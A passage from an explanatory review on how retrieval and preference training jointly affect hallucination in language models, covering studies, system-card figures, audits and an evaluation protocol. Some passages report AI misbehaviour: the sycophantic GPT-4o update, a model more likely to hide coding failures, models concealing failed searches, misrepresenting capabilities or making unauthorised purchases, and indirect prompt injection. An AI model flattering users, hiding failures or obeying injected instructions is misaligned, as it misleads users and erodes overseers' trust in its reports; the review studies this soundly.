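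After DPO on these pairs, Llama's accuracy with documents rose from 45.7% to 52.3%, averaged over three question sets and two search methods. The original model scored 34.2% without documents. Ordinary DPO, with documents in the prompt but without accounting for their order, reached about 50.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from preference training with documents, and about two points from accounting for document order. Qwen3-8B gained less, rising from 48.1% to 50.3%. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average for both models.

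The effect on abstention was weaker. On questions that the original model couldn't answer and that had no retrieved evidence, the trained Llama abstained only 21.8% of the time. When trained without the pairs that preferred "I don't know", it almost never abstained. The accuracy score treats abstentions and wrong answers the same, so it doesn't show how far hallucinations fell.

*Hit-RAG* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models on longer prompts with up to 20 passages, first with supervised fine-tuning on reference answers, then with DPO, and finally with GRPO. Most of the GRPO reward was for a correct answer, and a smaller part was for agreeing with a separate ranking model on each passage's relevance.

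Each of their DPO pairs contains a preferred right answer and a rejected wrong one. The rejected answer either misuses correct passages or follows misleading ones. If the model being trained failed to produce a right answer, a stronger model supplied one. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores at each stage.

| Stage | PopQA, accuracy | HotpotQA, word overlap | Biographies, facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
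| No documents | 20.6% | 40.9 | 64.4% |
| Documents | 52.1% | 55.4 | 73.5% |
| Documents and fine-tuning | 58.4% | 59.5 | 79.8% |
| Documents, fine-tuning and DPO | 62.4% | 63.2 | 82.1% |
| Documents, fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO | 63.1% | 64.1 | 82.6% |

On PopQA, the retrieved documents added 31.5 points, fine-tuning 6.3, DPO 4.0 and GRPO 0.7. Each gain depends on the stages before it, so DPO might have added more than 4.0 points if it had come directly after retrieval. Fine-tuning helped here but hurt in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the two studies used different training data.

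The two methods also train different responses to bad passages. Zhang and colleagues mark "I don't know" as the preferred response when the passages lack the answer and the model always gets it wrong. Liu and colleagues prefer the right answer even when the passages are misleading. That makes sense if the model can already answer from memory, because it learns to rely on that memory over a bad passage. If the answer came from the stronger model, it may be in neither the passages nor the trained model's memory, and the preference pair then resembles the ones that damaged Llama-2. The rise in accuracy suggests that such pairs did no great harm overall, but accuracy scores don't separate wrong answers from abstentions.

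Neither set of results includes the trained model without documents, so they can't show whether training and retrieval interact. RIMS did test that condition.

A model can also train with documents in the prompt and still not reason from them. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) examined search agents rewarded only for their final answers. Two of them scored 0.564 and 0.586 on HotpotQA for how faithfully their reasoning followed the retrieved text, and the paper concludes that such agents are not fully faithful to it. An agent that remembers the answer can earn the reward without using the documents.

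*CTRL-RAG* (2026) uses retrieved documents in both the prompt and the reward. The reward uses the model's own log-probabilities to favour answers based on the retrieved evidence over answers from memory. The reward gap between two answers in the log-odds formula therefore depends on the documents, so retrieval and preference training interact by design.

### Whether general reward models favour faithful answers

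Many developers use a general-purpose reward model instead of building a specialized reward. Its effect on retrieval depends on whether it gives higher scores to answers that use their sources well than to answers that don't.

*RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested 45 reward models on 1,485 pairs of answers to questions with retrieved documents. The best model, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, picked the better answer in 78.3% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Leading reward models scored above 90% on general tests. Skywork-Critic scored 85.9% on general helpfulness, 74.2% on whether to abstain and 68.1% on precise citation. If it were used to train a model, about a quarter of its judgements on pairs like the abstention ones would favour the worse answer.

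These errors affect the answers a system gives. Jin and colleagues used seven reward models to choose the best of 32 answers to questions that required several facts. Reward models that scored higher on the matching part of the benchmark generally improved the answers more, with an average correlation of 0.80.

The benchmark's labels are uncertain. Four commercial models rated each answer against detailed criteria, and their average rating decided which answer was better. When the same models compared the pairs directly, they agreed with those labels only 59.5 to 69.2% of the time. Some of the apparent failures may therefore come from how the models judged the answers, though human annotators' judgments agreed well with the labels.

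*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports that most of the open models and specialist reward models tested did only slightly better than chance on a similar benchmark. They often scored an attempted answer higher than an abstention even when the documents were insufficient. Many also scored shorter answers higher, unlike the reward that lengthened Llama-2's biographies. For the open models, this may be partly because the scoring used the probability of the whole answer, which generally falls with every added word. Training on pairs about the use of sources improved results in most categories, and the best model overall was a fine-tuned Ministral with 8 billion parameters.

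Human preferences can favor answers with irrelevant citations. In *Search Arena* (2025), users voted between answers from models with web search. Supporting and irrelevant citations increased an answer's appeal almost equally, with coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27, while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Training on these votes would reward a model for adding citations even when they are irrelevant.

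Other groups of users seem less swayed by the number of citations. *SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on answers about scientific literature, found a much weaker preference for answers with many citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), people judging answers to research questions preferred fewer citations from more varied sources. They also marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list. But a reader can spot that mismatch without opening a source, so this doesn't show that the judges checked whether the sources supported the claims.

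A purpose-built reward model may do better. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes one with four billion parameters that reached 83.9% accuracy on the paper's own benchmark. It was then used to train Qwen3-8B with the retrieved documents held fixed, so better searching could not account for any improvement. A higher reward during such training shows only that the model has learned to produce answers the reward model scores highly. An independent judge has to establish whether those answers are better grounded.

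### Why the credit can't be divided

Preference training is most likely to reinforce retrieval when the training prompts contain documents like those the model will receive in use and the preferred answers follow from those documents. The two conflict when the preferred answers depend on documents the model won't have, as with Llama-2's biographies. They can also conflict when the reward favours agreement with a source that is wrong.

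Using retrieved documents only to compute the reward may produce a milder conflict. The trained Qwen3-8B abstained on more than half of PopQA, so providing documents at inference would probably increase correct answers more than it reduced errors, as happened with TruthRL's Qwen model.

Dividing the credit between the documents and the training is harder still. The binary reward lowered Qwen3-8B's wrong answers on PopQA by 44.4 points, from 71.2% to 26.8%. The reward couldn't exist without the documents, and the documents affected the model only through training, because the model didn't see them. Removing either one would lose the whole improvement, so crediting each with the amount lost by removing it would count the 44.4 points twice. Giving each half would be an accounting convention, because no experiment shows that either produced 22.2 points by itself.

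When the same algorithm used a general quality score as its reward, 68.8% of PopQA answers were wrong. Replacing that score with the binary grader's reward lowered the error rate by 42.0 percentage points. To isolate the value of the documents, researchers would also need to test a grader with the same instructions as the binary one but no pages to consult.

The labels of a two-by-two design can hide this problem. If document-based grading shaped a model, the "training only" arm lacks documents only when the model answers, because they have already influenced its parameters. Preferences can also shape retrieval, as in *Reward-RAG* (Nguyen, Chin and Tai, 2024), which used a reward model to create training data for the retriever, the part of the system that selects documents. A "retrieval only" arm with that retriever would include the effects of preferences even if the language model were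 unchanged. For systems like these, a two-by-two experiment can measure the effect of switching documents on or off at the time of answering, but it can't separate the total contribution of retrieval from that of preference-based training.

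## Observations of deployed systems

Observations of deployed assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude usually cover only one of the four conditions in the two-by-two design, the one that combines retrieval grounding with preference-based training. They show which errors remain when people use the system, but they can identify the cause of an improvement only if one part of the system changed while the rest stayed the same, which seldom happens.

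### Error rates in system cards

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, describes the company's safety and reliability tests of the model. OpenAI gave models web search and prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, then used a grading model, which could also search the web, to look for false claims in their answers. Two of the models tested, o3 and GPT-5 thinking, reason at length before they answer.

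| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |

OpenAI also ran o3 and GPT-5 thinking on three public sets of factual prompts, with browsing on and off. GPT-5 thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3 in both conditions. If the factor was about the same with and without browsing, the newer model and the browsing tool reduced errors roughly independently on a ratio scale. But both factors could exceed five and still differ considerably, and GPT-5 differs from o3 in much more than preference-based training.

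Later figures come from new tests and don't continue this series. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) introduced GPT-5.2. According to Aigazine, a technology news site, 7.3% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers in the new tests had a major error, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The shares of incorrect claims were 1.1%, 1.5% and 0.8%, respectively.

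The August and December results both include GPT-5 thinking. Its rate of answers with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%, while its rate of false claims fell from 4.5% to 1.1%. Both changes probably occurred because OpenAI changed the prompts or the grading. Comparisons within one set of results are more reliable, and in such a comparison GPT-5.1 did worse than the model it replaced.

By late 2026 OpenAI was using a different test. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it collected ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, then measured whether a new model made any error in the same conversation and whether it repeated the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at the fastest settings. Two OpenAI cards from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra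 System Card* (2026), list this as their only hallucination test.

OpenAI warns that error rates are much higher on conversations that users have flagged for errors than in ordinary use. Testing on these conversations can also favour the newer model. Suppose two models are equally accurate, each getting 10% of questions wrong, and their errors are unrelated. If the test contains only questions the older model got wrong, its error rate is 100% and the newer model's is about 10%. The bias in OpenAI's comparison depends on how many of the flagged conversations came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Users also flag only the errors they notice, so the test can miss the persuasive mistakes that Wen and colleagues found in models trained on human approval.

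OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". The benchmark probably measures how often a model misrepresents its own capabilities, rather than how often it makes factual errors. OpenAI lists it under alignment, and the post describes Astra as three times less likely to misrepresent its capabilities, which matches the ratio of the two figures. A model that claims to have checked a database it can't open would fail such a test even if everything it said about the world was true.

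*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% on launch day, then changed them back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. That much variation is half of Astra's reported rate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card gives barely any details of the test and omits even the number of items.

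Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview reports separate tests for factual hallucinations, questions with false premises and what it calls input hallucinations. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that card by an outside writer, the model did better than any earlier Claude on nearly every measure of honesty. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes both hallucination and sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. Because both improved in the same release, the comparison can't establish whether the same change to training produced both improvements.

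### Why a new model differs in more than preference training

OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the composition of its pretraining data to how answers are graded in reinforcement learning. Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol measures the combined effect of these changes and any gains in knowledge or search skill. Results from the smaller GPT-6 models don't separate these causes either, because OpenAI trained those models with methods similar to Astra's, according to *Introducing GPT‑6 Sol and Luna*.

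In August 2026 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT, which *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as more reliable with facts and more focused in its answers. *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own measurement, answers with at least one factual error were about 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the update, because GPT-5.5 Instant is a different model. The updated Sol also gives shorter answers, which have fewer places for an error.

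OpenAI corrects for length in its health tests because longer answers tend to score higher. On one test, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score fell from 68.2 to 64.7.

Newer models sometimes make more errors than their predecessors. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that o3 gave wrong answers to 33% of the questions in PersonQA, a test about public figures, compared with 16% for its predecessor o1. Correct answers also rose, from 47% to 59%. Candid.Technology reported at the time that OpenAI explained the results by saying o3 made more claims overall, and that it called for more research into the cause. The share of questions with neither a right nor a wrong answer fell from 37% to 8%, which looks like the lower threshold for answering described earlier, though why the threshold fell is unknown.

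Alignment can also worsen between versions. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) cites a report in The New Stack that OpenAI's own tests found GPT-6.2 Astra twice as likely to hide failures in coding tasks, but it does not name the model used for comparison.

Replaying the same tasks with two models at least removes differences in what users ask. OpenAI did this with 50,319 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Sol received 42 flags for more serious misbehaviour, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Models can behave differently when they suspect a test, and GPT-6 Sol mentioned such a suspicion in its reasoning in 4.76% of tasks, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Leaving out those tasks barely changed the reduction in flags. The comparison can't show which part of GPT-6 Sol's training was responsible.

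### Text in the prompt and training in the model

One set of results in the Astra card does have all four arms, although it concerns written instructions rather than retrieved facts. OpenAI gave its models office tasks designed to provoke mistakes, such as making an unauthorised purchase. It ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, which is prompt text listing the actions that need the user's approval.

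| Tasks with a misaligned outcome | No policy | With policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy reduced misbehaviour by 10.8 percentage points in the older model and 0.4 in the newer one, Astra, an interaction of +10.4 points. A floor effect in percentage points does not fully explain this difference, because the policy also cut the odds of a bad outcome by about 62% in the older model and only 12% in Astra. Astra had apparently already learned most of what the policy contained. Training and prompt text can thus substitute for each other when both supply the same rule. Training is less able to substitute for retrieval when the model never learned the retrieved fact.

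Web access also makes assistants vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or other outside text, hoping that the assistant will obey them instead of its user. OpenAI trained Astra against attacks written by an automated adversary, and Astra resisted 99.79% of such injections on average, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

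A model that receives no outside text can't be misled by attacks contained in it, so training against these attacks reduces failures only when the model uses retrieval, but then it reduces them a good deal. Retrieval and this training therefore have a reinforcing interaction by construction. However, OpenAI trained the model on simulated attacks and doesn't describe the training as a comparison of preferred and rejected answers.

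Search tools can also fail. OpenAI gave models tasks that would normally need a search, made the tool unavailable, and counted how often the final answer didn't mention the problem. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol left it out about ten times as often as Astra. Answering from memory after a failed search is more misleading than doing so in a system without search, because the user has reason to think the model looked something up. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions it uses in its own products to discourage such deception, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use.

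### Commercial legal research tools

Outside auditors can test complete products, but they usually can't see how a product was trained or turn off its search. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested legal research tools whose makers had advertised retrieval as a way to prevent invented cases. They registered their questions and method in advance, asked each tool just over 200 questions, and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it.

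Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, hallucinated on 17% of the questions and answered 65% accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated on 33% and answered 42% accurately. A second Thomson Reuters tool, Ask Practical Law AI, also hallucinated on about 17%, but more than 60% of its answers were incomplete. GPT-4, which was given no legal documents, hallucinated on 43%.

The comparison with GPT-4 suggests that retrieval helps, but it isn't a controlled test. The companies hadn't disclosed everything about the models, prompts and training behind their tools, so each tool may differ from GPT-4 in several ways besides retrieval. Ask Practical Law AI's low hallucination rate is also partly due to how seldom it gave a complete answer.

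Some of the questions contained a false premise. One asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case, although she had joined the majority. A system that accepts this premise is being sycophantic as well as making a factual error. Having the judgment in the database doesn't help if the system searches for a dissent that doesn't exist, or if the model tends to go along with the question.

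The auditors were academics with no competing product. They deliberately chose hard questions, so the error rates they found are probably higher than those in everyday legal work. Thomson Reuters disputed the findings and cited better results from its own tests, but it had an interest in its product doing well. All these figures are for products from 2024.

### News answers and the end of "I can't help with that"

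In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common and were serious in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

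These categories overlap, and the 45% isn't a rate of factual error, because a true answer could still fail for attributing a statement to the wrong outlet. Some errors were failures to use current information. Several assistants named Francis as pope weeks after he died in April 2025, though any search would have turned up his death. The audit can't distinguish an assistant that didn't search from one that searched and ignored the result.

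Broadcasters know their own reporting well, so they can judge well whether an assistant has misrepresented it. They also compete with the assistants for readers and want AI companies to treat their material differently. Because "significant problem" is a broad category, that interest could affect the total, though a clear factual error, such as naming the wrong pope, would be an error whoever judged it.

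In August 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on ten false claims circulating online. It put each claim to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request to write something spreading it. It compared the results with those from a year earlier.

| Response to a false claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
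|---|---|---|
| Repeated it | 18% | 35% |
| Corrected it | 51% | 65% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |

NewsGuard attributes the change to the spread of web search. Chatbots that had once declined to discuss recent events now looked them up, and sometimes found sites built to spread propaganda. The figures are consistent with this explanation, since non-responses fell by 31 percentage points while repeated falsehoods rose by 17 and corrections by 14.

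The chatbots' greater willingness to answer can't explain the whole rise, because the share of answers that repeated the falsehood also went from 26% to 35%. Either the chatbots were attempting harder prompts they had previously skipped, or the pages they found misled them. The second possibility would match Setiawan's results with misleading passages.

However, the false claims and the models both changed over the year, and developers may have trained their models to decline less often when they added search. A third of the prompts also asked for help in spreading a falsehood, so the 35% includes both factual errors and compliance with harmful requests. NewsGuard sells data on false claims to AI companies, so it benefits when chatbots appear to need that data.

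### What users reward

Companies can train their products on users' reactions. If users can't tell when an answer only looks well supported, that training will reinforce such answers.

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had human raters check whether the citations in answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat supported the text. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The systems whose answers seemed most useful tended to have the least accurate citations. This was partly because a system can cite accurately by copying closely from web pages, but the copied text often doesn't quite answer the question. Four systems are too few to establish a general rule, and all four have since changed or closed.

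*Search Arena* provides more direct evidence. In its roughly 12,000 votes, irrelevant citations raised an answer's appeal almost as much as supporting ones. Users still preferred models that could search to models that relied on memory when a question called for search.

Under the RLHF formula with β = 0.1, training on such votes could multiply the weight of answers with a supporting citation by e^2.9, or about 18, and the weight of those with an irrelevant one by e^2.7, or about 15, relative to answers with no citation. This assumes that the extra reward for each kind of citation equals its *Search Arena* coefficient, 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones.

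| Answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No citation | 50% | 5% |
| Supporting citation | 37.5% | 74% |
| Irrelevant citation | 12.5% | 20% |

In this example, the trained model cites more, and more of its answers are supported. It also gives more answers with citations that don't support them, which are harder to recognise as unsupported than answers with no citation. The result would be worse if relevant pages were hard to find, since an irrelevant link earns nearly the same reward for less work. A developer can prevent this by having a grader open the cited pages, as in the retrieval-based rewards described in the previous section.

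### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-documented failure of training on user approval in a deployed assistant was in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April, after users complained that ChatGPT had become absurdly flattering. OpenAI published two accounts of the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

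In its earlier account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In the later one, it said the update had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and newer training data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so OpenAI was attributing the sycophancy to an interaction between them.

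Clicking a button rates one answer instead of comparing two, so training on these clicks isn't preference-based in the strict sense used here. It has the same weakness, though, because it rewards what users like. The update did well in OpenAI's usual tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

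ChatGPT had web search before, during and after these events. Restoring the earlier model removed the excessive flattery while search remained available, which suggests that the model's training caused it. Search evidently didn't prevent the problem, and it could do little about much of the behaviour. OpenAI described the model as validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions, and a user who wants approval for a rash decision usually isn't asking a question that a web page can answer.

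OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory of a user, another kind of retrieval, had made the sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. A year later, Bensal and colleagues found that the assistant's corrections were lost from stored notes, which is one way memory can make sycophancy worse.

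## How an evaluation can credit each intervention

OpenAI could trace ChatGPT's flattery to training because it restored the old model and left web search unchanged. An evaluation can make the same kind of comparison deliberately by testing every combination of the two interventions and keeping everything else the same.

### The four-arm protocol

The evaluator makes two copies of one checkpoint (a model's saved parameters) and gives one of them preference-based training. The checkpoint should already follow instructions, because a raw base model may not answer questions at all, and preference training would then get credit for teaching it to answer. Both copies answer the same questions with and without retrieved documents, under the same instructions and length limit.

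Both copies also need the same stored passages, so that the comparison isolates training's effect on how the model reads them. If each copy writes its own search queries, training can change what the model finds. The SafeSearch agent, for example, searched much less on harmful prompts after its training. A further run in which each copy does its own searching measures the complete system.

The evaluator marks each answer to a factual question as correct, wrong or an abstention. The evaluator also checks whether the retrieved passages support the answer in all four arms, including the two in which the model was not given the passages. A model can state from memory something that the passages support, so these two arms provide a baseline for support. On a separate set of harmful requests, the evaluator measures the rate of harmful answers and counts refusals and abstentions apart.

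The RLHF experiment on Llama-3.1-8B by Wei and colleagues shows why one score isn't enough. The rates are averages over four question sets.

| Share of questions | Neither | Retrieval only | RLHF only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 53.1% | 54.1% | 57.8% | 49.6% | −9.2 |
| Correct | 32.1% | 37.7% | 20.7% | 42.9% | +16.6 |
| Abstained | 14.8% | 8.2% | 21.5% | 7.5% | −7.4 |

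Without documents, RLHF reduced correct answers by 11.4 points. Wrong answers rose by 4.7 points and abstentions by the other 6.7, so the change in error rate alone understates the loss of correct answers. With documents, RLHF raised correct answers by 5.2 points.

A report on wrong answers would therefore give RLHF's effect without documents (+4.7 points) and with them (−4.5), retrieval's effect without RLHF (+1.0) and with it (−8.2), and the interaction (−9.2).

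Comparing the same results on the odds scale helps avoid mistaking a floor effect for an interaction. RLHF multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by 1.21 without documents and by 0.83 with them. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a ratio of 0.69. A ratio of 1 would mean no interaction, and a ratio below 1 means that the interventions reinforce each other. Both scales lead to the same conclusion here. These odds are calculated from averaged rates, so a careful analysis would also fit a model in which every question has its own starting odds.

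### How many questions it takes

An interaction combines the sampling errors of four rates, so it is harder to measure than a simple difference. With n separate questions in each arm, its 95% margin is

1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + p₃(1 − p₃) + p₄(1 − p₄)) / n]

where the four p's are the error rates. With rates near 50% and 1,000 questions per arm, the margin is about 6.2 points. The margin for a difference between two arms would be about 4.4.

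An evaluator planning a test usually wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the interaction really has the stated size. For an interaction of 5 points, this takes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 0.25 / 0.05²

or about 3,100 questions per arm. Halving the interaction to 2.5 points quadruples the requirement, to about 12,500.

Putting the same questions to all four arms reduces these numbers. Score each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 otherwise, and compute for each question

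d = both − retrieval only − training only + neither

The average of d is the interaction. A question that every arm gets wrong has d = 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, as does one that every arm gets right, so differences in difficulty largely cancel. If every pair of arms has the same correlation ρ across questions, the variance of the average is multiplied by 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.5, 1,000 shared questions give a margin of error of 4.4 points, and about 1,600 are enough to detect an interaction of 5 points. The evaluator can calculate the actual margin from the spread of d, without assuming a correlation. Questions that draw on the same document are not independent, so the analysis should treat them as a group.

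Even with shared questions, confirming a small interaction takes a large sample. RLHF's interaction with retrieval in Qwen was −2.0 points. At ρ = 0.5, a reliable test for an effect of that size would need about 9,800 questions.

Harmful answers pose a different problem because they are often rare. If all four rates are near 5%, 1,000 separate requests per arm give a margin of error for the interaction of 2.7 points, more than half the rate. On the odds scale, the margin is a factor of about 1.8 in either direction, so even a fairly large interaction could go undetected.

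These margins account for variation from the choice of questions, but not for variation between training runs. Suppose the interaction has a standard deviation of 2 points across random training seeds. A single run then leaves a margin of about 3.9 points, however many questions the evaluator asks, and averaging four runs halves it. This variation matters for claims about a training method, but not for an evaluation of one released model.

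### Shapley credit

Developers often want one number for each intervention. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, provides one. It adds the interventions in every possible order, records how much each changes the outcome when it arrives, and averages. Two interventions have only two orders. For Llama's wrong answers, these give:

| Order | Change from retrieval | Change from RLHF | Total |
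|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, then RLHF | +1.0 | −4.5 | −3.5 |
| RLHF, then retrieval | −8.2 | +4.7 | −3.5 |
| Average | −3.6 | +0.1 | −3.5 |

Retrieval receives credit for slightly more than the whole reduction, and RLHF for a negligible increase. With two interventions, each one's credit is its effect alone plus half the interaction. For RLHF, that is 4.7 − 4.6 = 0.1.

The method is attractive because the credits always add up to the total. But a credit of +0.1 makes it look as if RLHF did nothing, when its effect reversed between the two conditions. A developer whose product always searches should keep this RLHF, and one whose product never searches should drop it. The average is no use to either developer because it weights the two conditions equally, and real products don't encounter them equally often.

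The credit also depends on which outcome is measured. For correct answers, retrieval's credit is +13.9 points and RLHF's is −3.1, so RLHF looks harmful on this measure and neutral on the other.

The credit each intervention gets depends even more on the questions. On CRAG, which also supplied the training questions, Llama's error rate was 44.5% with neither intervention, 43.5% with retrieval, 35.3% with RLHF and 39.7% with both. RLHF's credit there is −6.5 points and retrieval's is +1.7, which reverses their ranking. The interaction is +5.4 on CRAG and between −10.5 and −18.1 on the other three sets. Reporting only the average would hide that RLHF reduced errors on questions like those in its training, even without documents.

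### Confounds and their controls

Adding documents also makes the prompt longer. To separate the effect of the content from the effect of length, the evaluator can run both copies of the model with irrelevant documents of the same length and compare the results with those from relevant documents. The arms without any documents are still necessary because irrelevant documents can themselves change a model's behavior. In the *MuninAI* test, a fixed set of abstracts made models abstain far more often.

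Poor search can make retrieval look useless, so an evaluation can add a condition that supplies documents known to contain the answer. This shows how much retrieval could help if the search worked. Checking whether a text contains the reference answer is a crude way to choose such documents. In tests by Joren and colleagues, that method missed about 24% of the contexts that people had labelled sufficient, while their automatic sufficiency rater missed 6.5%.

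The choice of questions can exaggerate retrieval's effect. If the evaluator drops every question that the model answers correctly from memory, the arm without retrieval starts with no correct answers, and any correct answer given with documents counts as a gain. The selection of questions should not depend on how any of the four arms performed.

An evaluation also needs to control for answer length, because padding can lower the number of errors per claim and brevity can lower the number per answer. The evaluator can ask for the same length in every arm or report both error rates.

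How much credit training gets depends on how the evaluation scores abstentions. For Llama on CRAG with documents, the ternary reward raised Wei and colleagues' truthfulness score by 31.9 points when an abstention scored zero. The gain was 23.7 points when an abstention scored −0.5 and 40.0 points when it scored +0.5. As a control, an evaluation can ask the questions again and require an answer, which shows whether training changed what the model can get right or only when it chooses to answer.

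Training a model to admit ignorance can also make it abstain on unrelated tasks. After R-Tuning, one model abstained on 91.3% of a set of school mathematics problems and solved 2.4%, down from 83.0% before the training. The model trained on the ternary reward solved 84.6%. A few hundred questions from outside the main subject would reveal this problem.

If supervised fine-tuning comes bundled with preference training, the control is another copy of the model fine-tuned only on the preferred answers. Wei and colleagues tested something close to this, a version fine-tuned on the model's own correct answers and, for questions it always failed, its own admissions of ignorance. With documents, this lowered Llama's error rate only from 54.1% to 53.5%, while one round of DPO on similar material lowered it to 51.1%. In Qwen, however, fine-tuning alone cut the error rate from 46.5% to 30.2%. If that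 fine-tuning had been one stage of a longer pipeline, the 16-point drop might have been credited to preference training.

The last confound is a judge that relies on the same sources as the reward. If both use the same outdated museum page, the model learns to give the old ticket price and the judge marks it correct, so training appears to remove an error it caused. The test needs its own sources and a different judge, and people should check a sample of the verdicts. Wei and colleagues rescored their CRAG results with three judge models and found that the ternary reward reduced errors by 24.1, 25.1 and 24.7 points. This makes it unlikely that bias in one judge explains the result. However, all three judges used the same reference answers, so rescoring can't reveal mistakes in those answers.

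A judge's errors can shrink a measured interaction or create a false one. If the judge misses 10% of wrong answers and marks 10% of the others as wrong in every arm, all differences shrink to 80% of their true size, so an interaction of 5 points appears as 4. If it misses an extra 10% of wrong answers only in the combined arm, perhaps because citations make them look sound, and half the answers there are wrong, that arm's measured error rate falls by 5 points. The evaluation then shows a reinforcing interaction that doesn't exist. Human checks should therefore cover each of the four arms separately.

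### Finding where the errors arise

The four arms measure how much each intervention changes the outcome, but two systems with the same error rate may need different repairs. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* that complex interactions between the search system and the language model produce new forms of hallucination. Diagnosing errors claim by claim helps distinguish these forms.

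*RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely applicable method in which a language model splits the system's answer, and a reference answer to the same question, into single claims. The model then checks whether the reference answer supports each claim in the system's answer, and whether any retrieved passage does. These two checks sort the claims into four groups. The table shows the results for GPT-4 with two search methods, averaged over ten sets of questions.

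| Claims in GPT-4's answers | Keyword search | Search by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| In the reference answer and the passages | 57.6% | 60.6% |
| In the reference answer only | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| In the passages only | 30.3% | 32.4% |
| In neither | 8.7% | 5.7% |

*RAGChecker* uses the word "hallucination" only for claims found in neither the retrieved passages nor the reference answer. Better search reduced the share of these claims by three points, but the share found only in the passages rose by about two, so the total share counted as incorrect fell by just one point. A developer who tracked only hallucination in this sense would conclude that better search had solved a third of the problem.

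Some of the claims found only in the passages may be true. If a visitor asks about the ticket price and the answer also gives the museum's correct opening hours, the extra claim counts as incorrect because the reference answer doesn't mention it. The 30% is therefore an upper limit on false or irrelevant material taken from documents, and it tends to be higher for models that add detail.

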